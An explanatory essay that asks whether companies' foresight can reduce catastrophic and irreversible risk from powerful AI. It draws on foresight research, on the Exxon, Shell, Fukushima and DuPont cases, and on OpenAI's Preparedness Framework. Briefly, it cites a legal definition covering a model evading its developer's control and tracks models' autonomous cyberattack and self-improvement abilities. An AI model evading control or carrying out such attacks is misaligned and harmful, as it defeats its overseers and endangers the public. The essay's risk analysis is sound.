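# Corporate foresight and powerful AI: whether firms can plan for catastrophic and irreversible risk

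## What is corporate foresight, and what would it have to do to make powerful AI safer?

Corporate foresight is a company's organised effort to detect change early, interpret it and base decisions on it. The practice dates from the 1950s. Rohrbeck (2021), in *The Historical background of Corporate Foresight*, traces it to two schools that disagreed about who should do it. In France, the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger favoured simple methods that decision-makers could use together. In the United States, Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, favoured sophisticated methods used by expert analysts. Business interest grew after Shell's scenario work ahead of the 1973 oil crisis. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, list Cisco, Daimler, Siemens, Pepsi and Deutsche Bank among the firms that have built foresight units.

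Rohrbeck and Kum divide corporate foresight into three steps. "Perceiving" means picking up signals of change before competitors do. "Prospecting" means making sense of those signals, using scenarios, analogies and maps of how a system behaves, and choosing a course of action. "Probing" means trying out that course through prototypes, consumer tests, research projects or new ventures. *Corporate Foresight*, by Rohrbeck and Gemünden, describes three roles for foresight staff. The two more familiar ones are exploring new business fields and supplying new ideas. The third, which is the closest to safety work, is acting as an internal "opponent" who challenges innovation projects to make them better.

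Corporate foresight has a commercial purpose, though. In the definition that Rohrbeck quotes from his earlier work with two colleagues, it is meant to "lay the foundation for future competitive advantage". The same purpose shapes how researchers measure foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum score a firm from one to four on each of the three steps and take the lowest score as its overall maturity. They then score how complex and how volatile the firm's environment is, and take the higher score as its need for foresight. A firm whose maturity equals its need is "vigilant", one that falls two or more levels short is "in danger", and one with more foresight than it needs is "neurotic". These ratings measure how well a firm's foresight fits its market, so an AI company that anticipated its rivals' moves could rate as vigilant and still have no plan for harm to people who have no dealings with it.

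### One decision, four kinds of work

Forecasting, scenario planning and risk management all contribute to foresight, and people often use the terms loosely. Suppose a company has just finished an AI model that is far better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software, and the board must decide whether to release it.

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. For example, the board might hear that there is a 5% chance that attackers using the model will cause more than a billion dollars of damage within a year of its release.

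A scenario is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability attached, that planners use to test a plan. The company's planners might write three: criminals start using the model before software makers can repair the flaws, a rival gives away an equally good model two months later, or a foreign government steals the model. They would ask whether the release plan would still work in each. They could also use back-casting, where they start from an outcome (here a disaster) and work backwards to the decisions that would avoid it.

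Risk management deals with known dangers. Its usual definition comes from ISO 31000, an international guideline quoted in the online glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). ERA's *Risk management* defines the term as the coordinated activities that direct and control an organisation with regard to risk, and ERA's *Risk* defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the release decision, a risk manager would enter misuse by hackers in a register beside lawsuits and outages, estimate its likelihood and consequences, name someone responsible, and limit who may use the model. Because risk is defined in terms of objectives, harm to outsiders counts only so far as the company has made their safety one of its objectives, or expects the harm to lead to fines and lost customers.

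Corporate foresight would have started a year or more before the board meeting. Someone would have noticed how fast the models were improving at finding flaws, commissioned the forecasts and scenarios, and persuaded the board to decide in advance what it would do. The company could then have built its safeguards while the model was still in training. Once the model is finished and customers are waiting, most of the easy options are gone.

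The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, sharply distinguishes forecasting, which attempts to predict a single "correct" future, from foresight, which works with several plausible ones. That is a little unfair to forecasters, since a forecast that gives an attack a 5% chance allows for both an attack and no attack. It also understates how much foresight needs forecasting. A board with three frightening scenarios can't decide how much to spend on each if it has no idea how likely they are. *Futures and foresight*, from the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), is more accurate in treating the two as complements.

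This kind of foresight can also inform near-term decisions. The Institute for the Future's *Four ways to build a more foresightful organization* describes how the German engineering company Bosch uses scenarios to assess the risks of immediate decisions, such as whether to build a new factory. But Bosch can sell or close a factory that turns out badly, while some consequences of releasing an AI model cannot be undone.

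### Transformative, catastrophic, irreversible

Transformative AI, or "powerful AI" in plainer terms, is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, a comparison that goes back to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that definition and later ones ambiguous and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most areas of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, so this level fits Karnofsky's definition. They think AI could reach this level without resembling a human mind, for instance as many separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks.

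A catastrophic risk is a chance, often small, of harm such as many deaths or the loss of a large share of an economy. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a version of this risk with numerical thresholds. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and a developer's model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

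Those thresholds are low compared with the dangers the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) covers outcomes that would annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and its list includes badly programmed superintelligence.

Harm is irreversible if no later decision or payment can undo it, whatever its size. Two billion dollars' worth of wrecked buildings is a catastrophe by the Californian measure, but builders can replace them. The QWERTY keyboard, one of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of lock-in, is very hard to displace and does little damage. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources then available. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, can meet that test, because strangers will copy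 them and no recall will reach every copy. The same is true of published knowledge. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice and instead made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. The research soon appeared in the open literature, where anyone interested in smallpox could read it.

Companies usually learn by trying, failing and correcting. A carmaker, for example, recalls faulty brakes, compensates the injured and redesigns the part. This works only if people survive the error and learn from it in time for the next attempt. An irreversible catastrophe removes both conditions, so Bostrom concludes that waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is unworkable for the risks he describes. Someone has to anticipate the danger and bear the cost of prevention before any disaster has happened.

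A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of disaster is low. Suppose that each release of a new model carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 50 releases without one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of disaster. A company with 50 clean releases would therefore have seen the more likely outcome, and its own experience would give it little reason to stop.

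Even so, not every trial is reckless, because people can learn something about large failures from small ones with the same cause. Bostrom grants that small meteor impacts help in estimating the odds of a big one, though he adds that most of the gravest risks have no precedent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether milder transformations would come before a radical one and serve as a warning, and they note that preparing for a change without warning signs would be quite different. Holding a model back also means forgoing benefits such as those California's legislators expect from AI in medicine and wildfire forecasting.

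### Three kinds of firm

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Californian law sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which most people in the field call a safety framework. Frontier developers decide what to train, how to test it, whether to release it, and how much to use it internally before anyone outside the company has seen it. The law requires the large ones to assess the risk of that internal use.

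The firms that finance and supply developers include investors, lenders, chipmakers and data centre operators. They know much less than a developer does about what a given model can do, but they can attach conditions before a training run begins, because it can't start without the money and computing power they provide.

The firms that use AI are the largest group by far. A hospital, a bank or an electricity company decides which of its systems an AI can access, how much the AI can do without approval, and whether staff could still do the job if they had to switch it off. Such a firm can cause irreversible harm with a model that looked safe when the developer released it. Senate Bill 53 requires only developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, so any foresight about catastrophe among users, investors and suppliers has to come from other laws or from the firms themselves.

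### Five links

For foresight in any of these firms to make powerful AI safer, five things have to happen, in order.

1. The firm sees the danger. This fails when its scouts watch rivals and customers and nobody watches what the product could do to outsiders.
2. The firm weighs the danger properly. This fails when managers round a small probability down to zero, or count only the losses that would reach the company's own accounts.
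3. The firm commits to a response. This fails when the promise is vague enough to reinterpret, or when the people who made it can drop it at will.
4. The firm carries out the response when that costs money. This fails when a delay would lose a big customer or a funding round and the executives decide that the case in front of them is an exception.
5. The response changes the outcome even though rivals act too. This fails when a competitor goes ahead with the very thing that the careful firm refused to do.

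Ordinary corporate foresight covers only part of what making powerful AI safer would require. The definition that Rohrbeck quotes ends with the organisation's own response and the advantage it gains, and doesn't cover whether anyone outside the organisation is safer. Even within that narrower scope, many firms struggle to turn insight into action. Rohrbeck explains this as a dilemma in which top managers need to interpret the material but have too little time and attention to look at it.

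The risk of failure also compounds across the five links. If each link held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Assuming independence is too pessimistic, since a board that weighs a danger well is probably more likely to commit to a response. Even so, a company could be fairly good at every link and still fail more often than not.

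### Who can steer?

People who put their hopes in the leaders of AI companies point to what those leaders control. A developer learns what its model can do before any regulator does, holds the only copy until it chooses to share it, and can postpone a release in an afternoon, while a legislature might need two years to pass a law. A developer's practices can also spread. The major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory for large developers. The law now requires those companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that starts at one or two firms can become binding on others. The legislators wrote that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

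The opposing view is that a single firm in a competitive market cannot steer events, however wise its leaders are. Bostrom argues that reducing a risk to everyone is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because whoever provides it gets only a small share of the benefit. Rohrbeck and Kum warn that competitors may eventually offset any advantage a firm gains from foresight. Competitors can also offset a firm's restraint by releasing what it withheld. California's legislators expect that models from smaller developers, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, so it is not enough for the leading companies to be careful. Perhaps the most discouraging evidence for this view is Bostrom's history of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which happened even though people had predicted it.

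Both sides can accept that developers know the most and that competition pushes against caution. They disagree about what happens after one firm holds back. If other developers follow, or a government turns the firm's practice into a rule, one company's foresight protects people far beyond its own customers. Otherwise, holding back only delays the danger by about as long as the nearest rival needs to catch up, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it to build defences.

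## Has foresight changed what companies did?

Few researchers have tested whether corporate foresight changes what companies do. The most direct evidence comes from a survey that compared firms' foresight with their later profits, a set of workshops that tracked how scenarios changed experts' advice, and a contest between people and AI models to predict which new ventures would raise the most money. All of this evidence concerns ordinary business and investment decisions. The evidence on harm to outsiders consists of case histories.

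### Do firms with better foresight earn more?

In the autumn of 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 European multinationals with revenues above €100 million to answer 35 questions about their foresight practices and 10 about their business environment. Of the 135 that took part, 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. They rated 36% of the 83 as "vigilant", meaning that their foresight matched what their market demanded. Another 48% had too little foresight and 16% had more than they needed.

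Seven years later the researchers looked up the profits of 70 of these firms and the stock market value of 42. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the firms in the top fifth of their industries by profitability and 24% of those in the bottom fifth. On average, the vigilant firms had a profitability of 16%, against 12% for their industries, and their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, against 25% for the whole sample.

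Rohrbeck and Kum tested whether good foresight and good profits go together only because well-run companies tend to have both. They compared companies' foresight in 2008 with their profits in the same year. The most profitable companies were worse prepared than the least profitable ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if good management explained both. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that successful companies saw no need to prepare.

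That finding supports their case, but it weakens another of their tests. Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of the vigilant firms moved into a better performance group, compared with 9% of the others. If the vigilant firms started lower, they had more room to rise, and a company that has had a bad year tends to return towards the average whatever it does. But returning to the average wouldn't explain why so many of them finished in the top fifth, so there may well be a real advantage.

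The size of the advantage is hard to determine. Rohrbeck and Kum call a difference significant if it exceeds 15%, and they did not run a statistical test. The groups were also small. Rohrbeck and Kum describe ten vigilant firms that finished at the top, which implies a top group of about sixteen. If three of those ten had had average results in 2015, the vigilant share of the top group would have dropped from 63% to 54%.

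The study also lacks profit figures for 13 firms and doesn't explain why. The period began with a financial crisis, and companies that collapsed or were bought by competitors are the most likely to be missing. The study understates the benefits of foresight if most of the missing firms had little of it, but overstates them if some saw a change coming, bet heavily on it and failed.

A correlation between foresight and later profit among the firms that remained can't show that a company would earn more by setting up a foresight unit, because patient owners or a large research budget could produce both. Rohrbeck and Kum themselves list ownership, research spending and past performance as factors that a larger study should control for. EDHEC, a French business school, makes a stronger claim in its summary, where it treats the study as a clear demonstration that companies benefit from preparing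 for the future.

The successes that Rohrbeck and Kum describe are all commercial, and include sugar-free chocolate, mobile payments, car-sharing and a new line of perfumes. They also describe failures, including an aircraft manufacturer that did market research and documented the results but never used them in its strategy. So a firm can fail to act on foresight even when its own sales are at stake.

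### Do scenarios change people's minds?

Many things besides foresight affect a company's profits. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied a more immediate effect, whether scenarios change what experts recommend. They had found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students. In one of the two that measured confidence, MBA students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios; in the other, psychology undergraduates became more sure.

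Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal transportation agency in the United States. The experts who took part included owners of haulage firms, logistics executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice in planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. A few days beforehand, each expert gave a view on every proposed investment and, for the first two workshops, said how confident they were. At the workshop, each expert read one scenario, discussed it with a group, judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, and answered the original questions again. The groups then compared all the scenarios and answered the questions once more.

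After seeing all the scenarios, the experts at the port had changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it in 69.5% of their judgements. Yet their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, which suggests that the scenarios did not cure overconfidence.

After working with a single scenario, experts at the port tended to shift their judgements towards investments that suited it. When an investment was useful in the scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it was wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed about 36% of their judgements, roughly half the rate of everyone else.

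At the federal agency, the researchers asked 27 experts to choose among four strategies for 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The strategies ranged in flexibility from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

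The study had no control group, and some people would answer differently the second time even without a workshop, so the share of changed judgements is weak evidence by itself that the workshops had an effect. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, which makes the direction of the changes more convincing. But they decided which investments were "useful" by counting the votes of the same experts whose judgements they were tracking, which builds in some of the agreement. In the test of flexibility, they also treated 351 answers from only 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. None of the experts would have to answer for their recommendations, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

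Still, a shift towards flexibility would help firms avoid irreversible harm. A developer that gives a new model to a few customers first can still withdraw it, which it can't do after publishing the weights. The finding about certainty is less encouraging, because scenarios would most need to change the minds of executives who are sure that a release is safe.

### Are language models better at it?

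Scenario exercises depend on people imagining the future well. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested whether language models can do this better than people. The task was to predict which of 30 American technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions before the results were known, so no model could have memorised the answers.

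Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 people with managerial experience and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without any technology. Everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 is the average result of guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored around 0.7. The investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order. For the best investor, the paper reports 67% in its results and roughly 60% elsewhere.

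The models' lead over ordinary managers is convincing, but their lead over skilled people is less certain. The gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Gemini was also picked after the results were in as the best of about twenty models, so luck probably raised its score more than it raised the score of the best of three investors. The researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects and no human participants. The models scored somewhat lower, although GPT-5 and Gemini again ranked near the top.

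One of the smaller findings matters more for catastrophic risk than the main result, because it shows that a forecaster can be good on average and still miss the few outcomes that matter most. A few Kickstarter projects raised most of the money, so the researchers also checked how well each ranking picked out the top five. The managers' combined choices captured 85% of the money that the true top five raised, and the best investor's captured 50%, even though the investor's ranking was better overall. Correctly predicting many routine product launches does not show that someone can predict a disastrous one.

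Crowdfunding is also an easy setting in other ways. The result arrives within weeks, and competitors don't change their behaviour in response to the prediction. Csaszar and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to longer horizons or to situations in which rivals and regulators react. The contest also didn't require anyone to take unwelcome action based on a prediction, and in the best-known corporate cases this was usually harder than making the prediction.

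### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

According to Phadnis and colleagues, Shell was the first company reported to use scenario planning, in the late 1960s. Its handling of the oil shock made the method famous, and by 1981, 38% of America's thousand largest companies said they used it.

Pierre Wack, the planner most closely associated with this work, noticed that several oil-exporting countries were earning more than they could usefully spend. These countries had good reason to pump less and wait for higher prices, but Western oil companies were planning for cheap and growing supplies. Wack's first scenarios had little effect because managers found nothing in them to act on. In 1972 his team presented a new set, which showed managers why their plans could not work if the exporters followed their own interests. When prices soared, Shell was quicker than its rivals to stop expanding basic refining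 and to invest in equipment that got more petrol and other valuable products out of each barrel.

Shell's planners saw the danger, senior managers took it seriously, and the company changed its investments. The last step, changing the outcome even though rivals also act, was unusually easy because Shell only had to come through the oil shock in better shape than other oil companies, not prevent it. Its rivals' slowness helped.

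Much of this story comes from Wack himself, and we can't know how Shell would have responded to the 1973 oil shock without his scenarios. It might have cut back on refineries anyway once demand fell. The scenarios probably helped, but the case is weaker evidence for the value of foresight than its fame suggests.

### Exxon and the climate

Exxon's scientists saw further ahead than Shell's planners did. On 12 November 1982, M. B. Glaser, a manager of environmental programmes at Exxon's research arm, sent colleagues a briefing, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982), for their "information and guidance". It included a graph of projected global warming as carbon dioxide built up.

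Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked that graph and others like it against the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers and found 16 temperature projections, reported between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had modelled 12 of these, mostly with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed trends fell within the margin of error.

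By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some of the misses happened because a model assumed the wrong amount of carbon dioxide, a mistake about fuel use rather than the climate. With that corrected, 12 of the 16 were accurate. The study's highest figure, 83%, comes from counting whole graphs and tables instead of individual projections, and 10 of those 12 matched the observed warming. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent scientists.

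The study also gives each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that did no better than that assumption scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable within five years of 2000.

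The company used this knowledge very differently in public. The Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader* describes a draft memo from August 1988 that acknowledged the scientific consensus on the role of fossil fuels and then advised the company to emphasise uncertainty. Exxon later helped found and lead the Global Climate Coalition, which PBS's *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* describes as an alliance of large companies that opposed government limits on emissions. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science did not allow "reasonable predictions", although Exxon's own scientists had been making them for two decades. Inside Climate News (2015) reported that Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist who had worked with those scientists, called the company's position "rather appalling" for a scientific organisation.

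Brian Flannery, who led much of the company's climate modelling, told the Los Angeles Times that politicians were proposing drastic emissions cuts without understanding how disruptive they would be. He had a point, since a 10% cut within a few years would have been very hard on industry and consumers. But a company can warn about that disruption without casting doubt on its own findings.

Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damages and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. Their lack of neutrality matters little for the accuracy figures, which other researchers can check against public temperature records, but it matters more for what the company intended, where readers have to rely on a selection of documents. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a 1989 Exxon memo that advised more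 emphasis on the costs and "political realities" of dealing with climate change. That memo shows only what one strategist recommended, so Raymond's statements, which he made in public while in charge, are better evidence of what the company did.

So Exxon saw the danger but failed when it had to commit to a response. Acting alone might have achieved little, because other companies would have sold whatever oil Exxon left in the ground, but Exxon could have supported rules that applied to all of them. Instead, it used its influence to oppose such rules.

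### Fukushima and Onagawa

The tsunami risk at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant threatened its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), as well as the public. In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off the north-east coast. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO used this warning to calculate that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres, and the four most exposed reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea.

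TEPCO's managers heard about the 15.7-metre estimate that summer. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken around four years to build, and they doubted the panel's assumption about where the earthquake could happen. They asked a civil engineering society to study the question and ordered no new protection while they waited. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant's electrical equipment and most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

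Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 metres. The plant stood 14.8 metres above the sea before the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, and its reactors shut down safely. Much of the credit usually goes to Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and former vice-president of the company, who argued for a high site in the late 1960s. The company then estimated that a tsunami would reach about 3 metres, but Hirai pointed to a much larger one that had struck the region in 869.

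The two companies differed in their circumstances as well as in whether they listened. Tohoku Electric chose the height of its site before it built anything, when raising the site was fairly cheap. In the 1960s, TEPCO had cut a bluff of about 35 metres down to 10 so that the reactors would stand on firmer rock and need less power to pump seawater. By 2008, its managers were dealing with a plant that had been running for decades.

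The wall might not have worked, either. If TEPCO had started building it in 2008, it might not have finished by March 2011. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, reasoning that a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake. But TEPCO had quicker and cheaper options, such as watertight doors and backup power on higher ground. Its managers weighed the danger badly, because they treated doubt about the estimate as a reason to wait for a better one and meanwhile kept running the reactors as if the right figure were 6 metres.

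### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the science but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. DuPont researched substitutes for the remaining uses but cut back this work in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

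In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits the next year, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Early in March 1988, three senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise and stop production, but it refused. Later that month, after a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

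Regulation and substitutes account for much of DuPont's move away from CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company was well placed to make replacements, but they would cost several times as much, and few customers would buy them while cheap CFCs were available. A binding limit on CFCs created a market for the replacements. The treaty also limited producers in every country that joined, so DuPont had less reason to fear that rivals would keep selling CFCs as it cut back.

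The timing suggests that the science mattered as well. The panel's report came out between DuPont's refusal and its announcement, while the treaty and the prospects for substitutes stayed the same. DuPont seems to have responded to evidence of harm once it could afford to, although it may also have expected the report to lead to stricter rules. Either way, its decision came 14 years after the first warning, which was from university chemists, not DuPont's own planners.

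### Threats to the firm and harm to others

These cases suggest that companies respond differently to predicted threats to themselves than to predicted harm they do to others. Shell prepared for an oil shock that would hit its own business. Exxon's scientists foresaw that the world would warm and that laws might restrict the company's product, and Exxon fought the laws.

Supran and colleagues write that Shell had known about potential global warming since at least the 1980s. In 1989, Shell announced that it was redesigning a North Sea gas platform to stand higher because it expected sea levels to rise. The company acted on this prediction to protect its platform, but it kept selling the fuels that were raising sea levels.

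Two of the cases don't fit this pattern well. TEPCO's managers put off acting on the tsunami risk even though it threatened the company itself, which depended on the Japanese government to survive after the accident. DuPont gave up a profitable product because it harmed other people. DuPont's case is easier to explain, since the treaty and the substitutes had brought the company's interests closer to everyone else's. Fukushima shows that self-interest isn't enough to make a company act when the threat is rare and the expense is immediate.

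The cost of the remedy explains the four cases almost as well as who gets hurt. Raising a platform by a metre or two costs an oil company far less than giving up oil. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while fossil fuels were nearly all of Exxon's. TEPCO faced a large bill and did nothing, even though the company itself was partly at risk. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

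For a frontier developer, both explanations are discouraging. Much of the harm from a catastrophic model would fall on outsiders, and the most certain remedy, withholding the model, would require giving up the company's main product. In that respect a developer is more like Exxon than DuPont. Cheaper precautions, such as restricting who can use a model, are more likely to be adopted, as are rules that also bind rivals.

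Famous cases are also a selected sample. Shell's scenarios are famous because oil prices soared soon afterwards, while planners at other companies who warned of shocks that never came have been forgotten. TEPCO's estimate looks prophetic because the tsunami came. When a company foresees a harm and quietly prevents it, there is no disaster and investigators don't search its files, so the record probably makes companies look worse at protecting outsiders than they are. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because companies that foresaw a harm and kept quiet have a strong reason to keep their files closed.

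The cases therefore don't establish how often corporate foresight leads to action, but they do show that a company can foresee a risk and still not act on it. Exxon had some of the best climate projections available and argued in public that nobody could make them. Its conduct is evidence against the hope that an AI developer with good enough forecasts will act on them without further pressure.

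## How do AI developers look ahead, and how accurate have they been?

AI developers may not have forecasts as good as the ones Exxon had and misused. They use a model's size and earlier models to estimate what it will be able to do. Once the model is built, they test it, compare the results with danger levels they set beforehand, and then argue in writing that it is safe enough to go ahead.

### Extrapolating from computing power and past models

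The most reliable of these predictions concerns a model's average error. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its error, known as the loss, falls smoothly as developers put more computing power into training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model gives the formula that the company used:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power, L is the loss, c is the loss that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. b is negative. If it were −0.05, ten times the computing power would multiply the rest of the loss, L − c, by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

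Particular abilities, such as hacking into a bank, are harder to predict than the loss, and they matter more to a board deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's score on part of a programming test, but its report on the model also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Forecasters also extrapolate from one released model to the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that trend for a year gives about 3.3 hours (2^(12/7)) by early 2026. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,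 was about 12 hours.

METR has few tasks that long, so the 12 hours is a rough estimate. But METR had already noticed that the doublings seemed to be coming faster in 2024, and a doubling time of four months would have given 8 hours, much closer to that estimate. The hard part of such a forecast is knowing which period of past data to extrapolate from.

### Tests and thresholds

Once a model exists, its developer can test it for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks that stand in for harmful ones, such as finding flaws in software that the testers have set up for the purpose. The developer then compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of them.

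OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most detailed public example of how the process works. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability only if it can measure it and the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must also be unable to cause the harm on that scale without frontier AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

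Before OpenAI releases a model, testers run automated tests on it at its most capable settings, using a version that rarely refuses requests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the scores are unclear, experts probe the model by hand. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

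OpenAI sensibly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results out of a model after its release. A model can therefore be below a threshold on the day of the decision and above it some months later, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of ability. For cybersecurity, they are as follows.

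| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before release; add safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; apply safeguards during development as well as before release |

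OpenAI anticipated the High level well. In its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company reported that its models' success rate in hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

The Critical level came as more of a surprise. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, said the cyber threshold for Critical "sounds extremely high". Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that threshold. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and on tests from the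 previous few days.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

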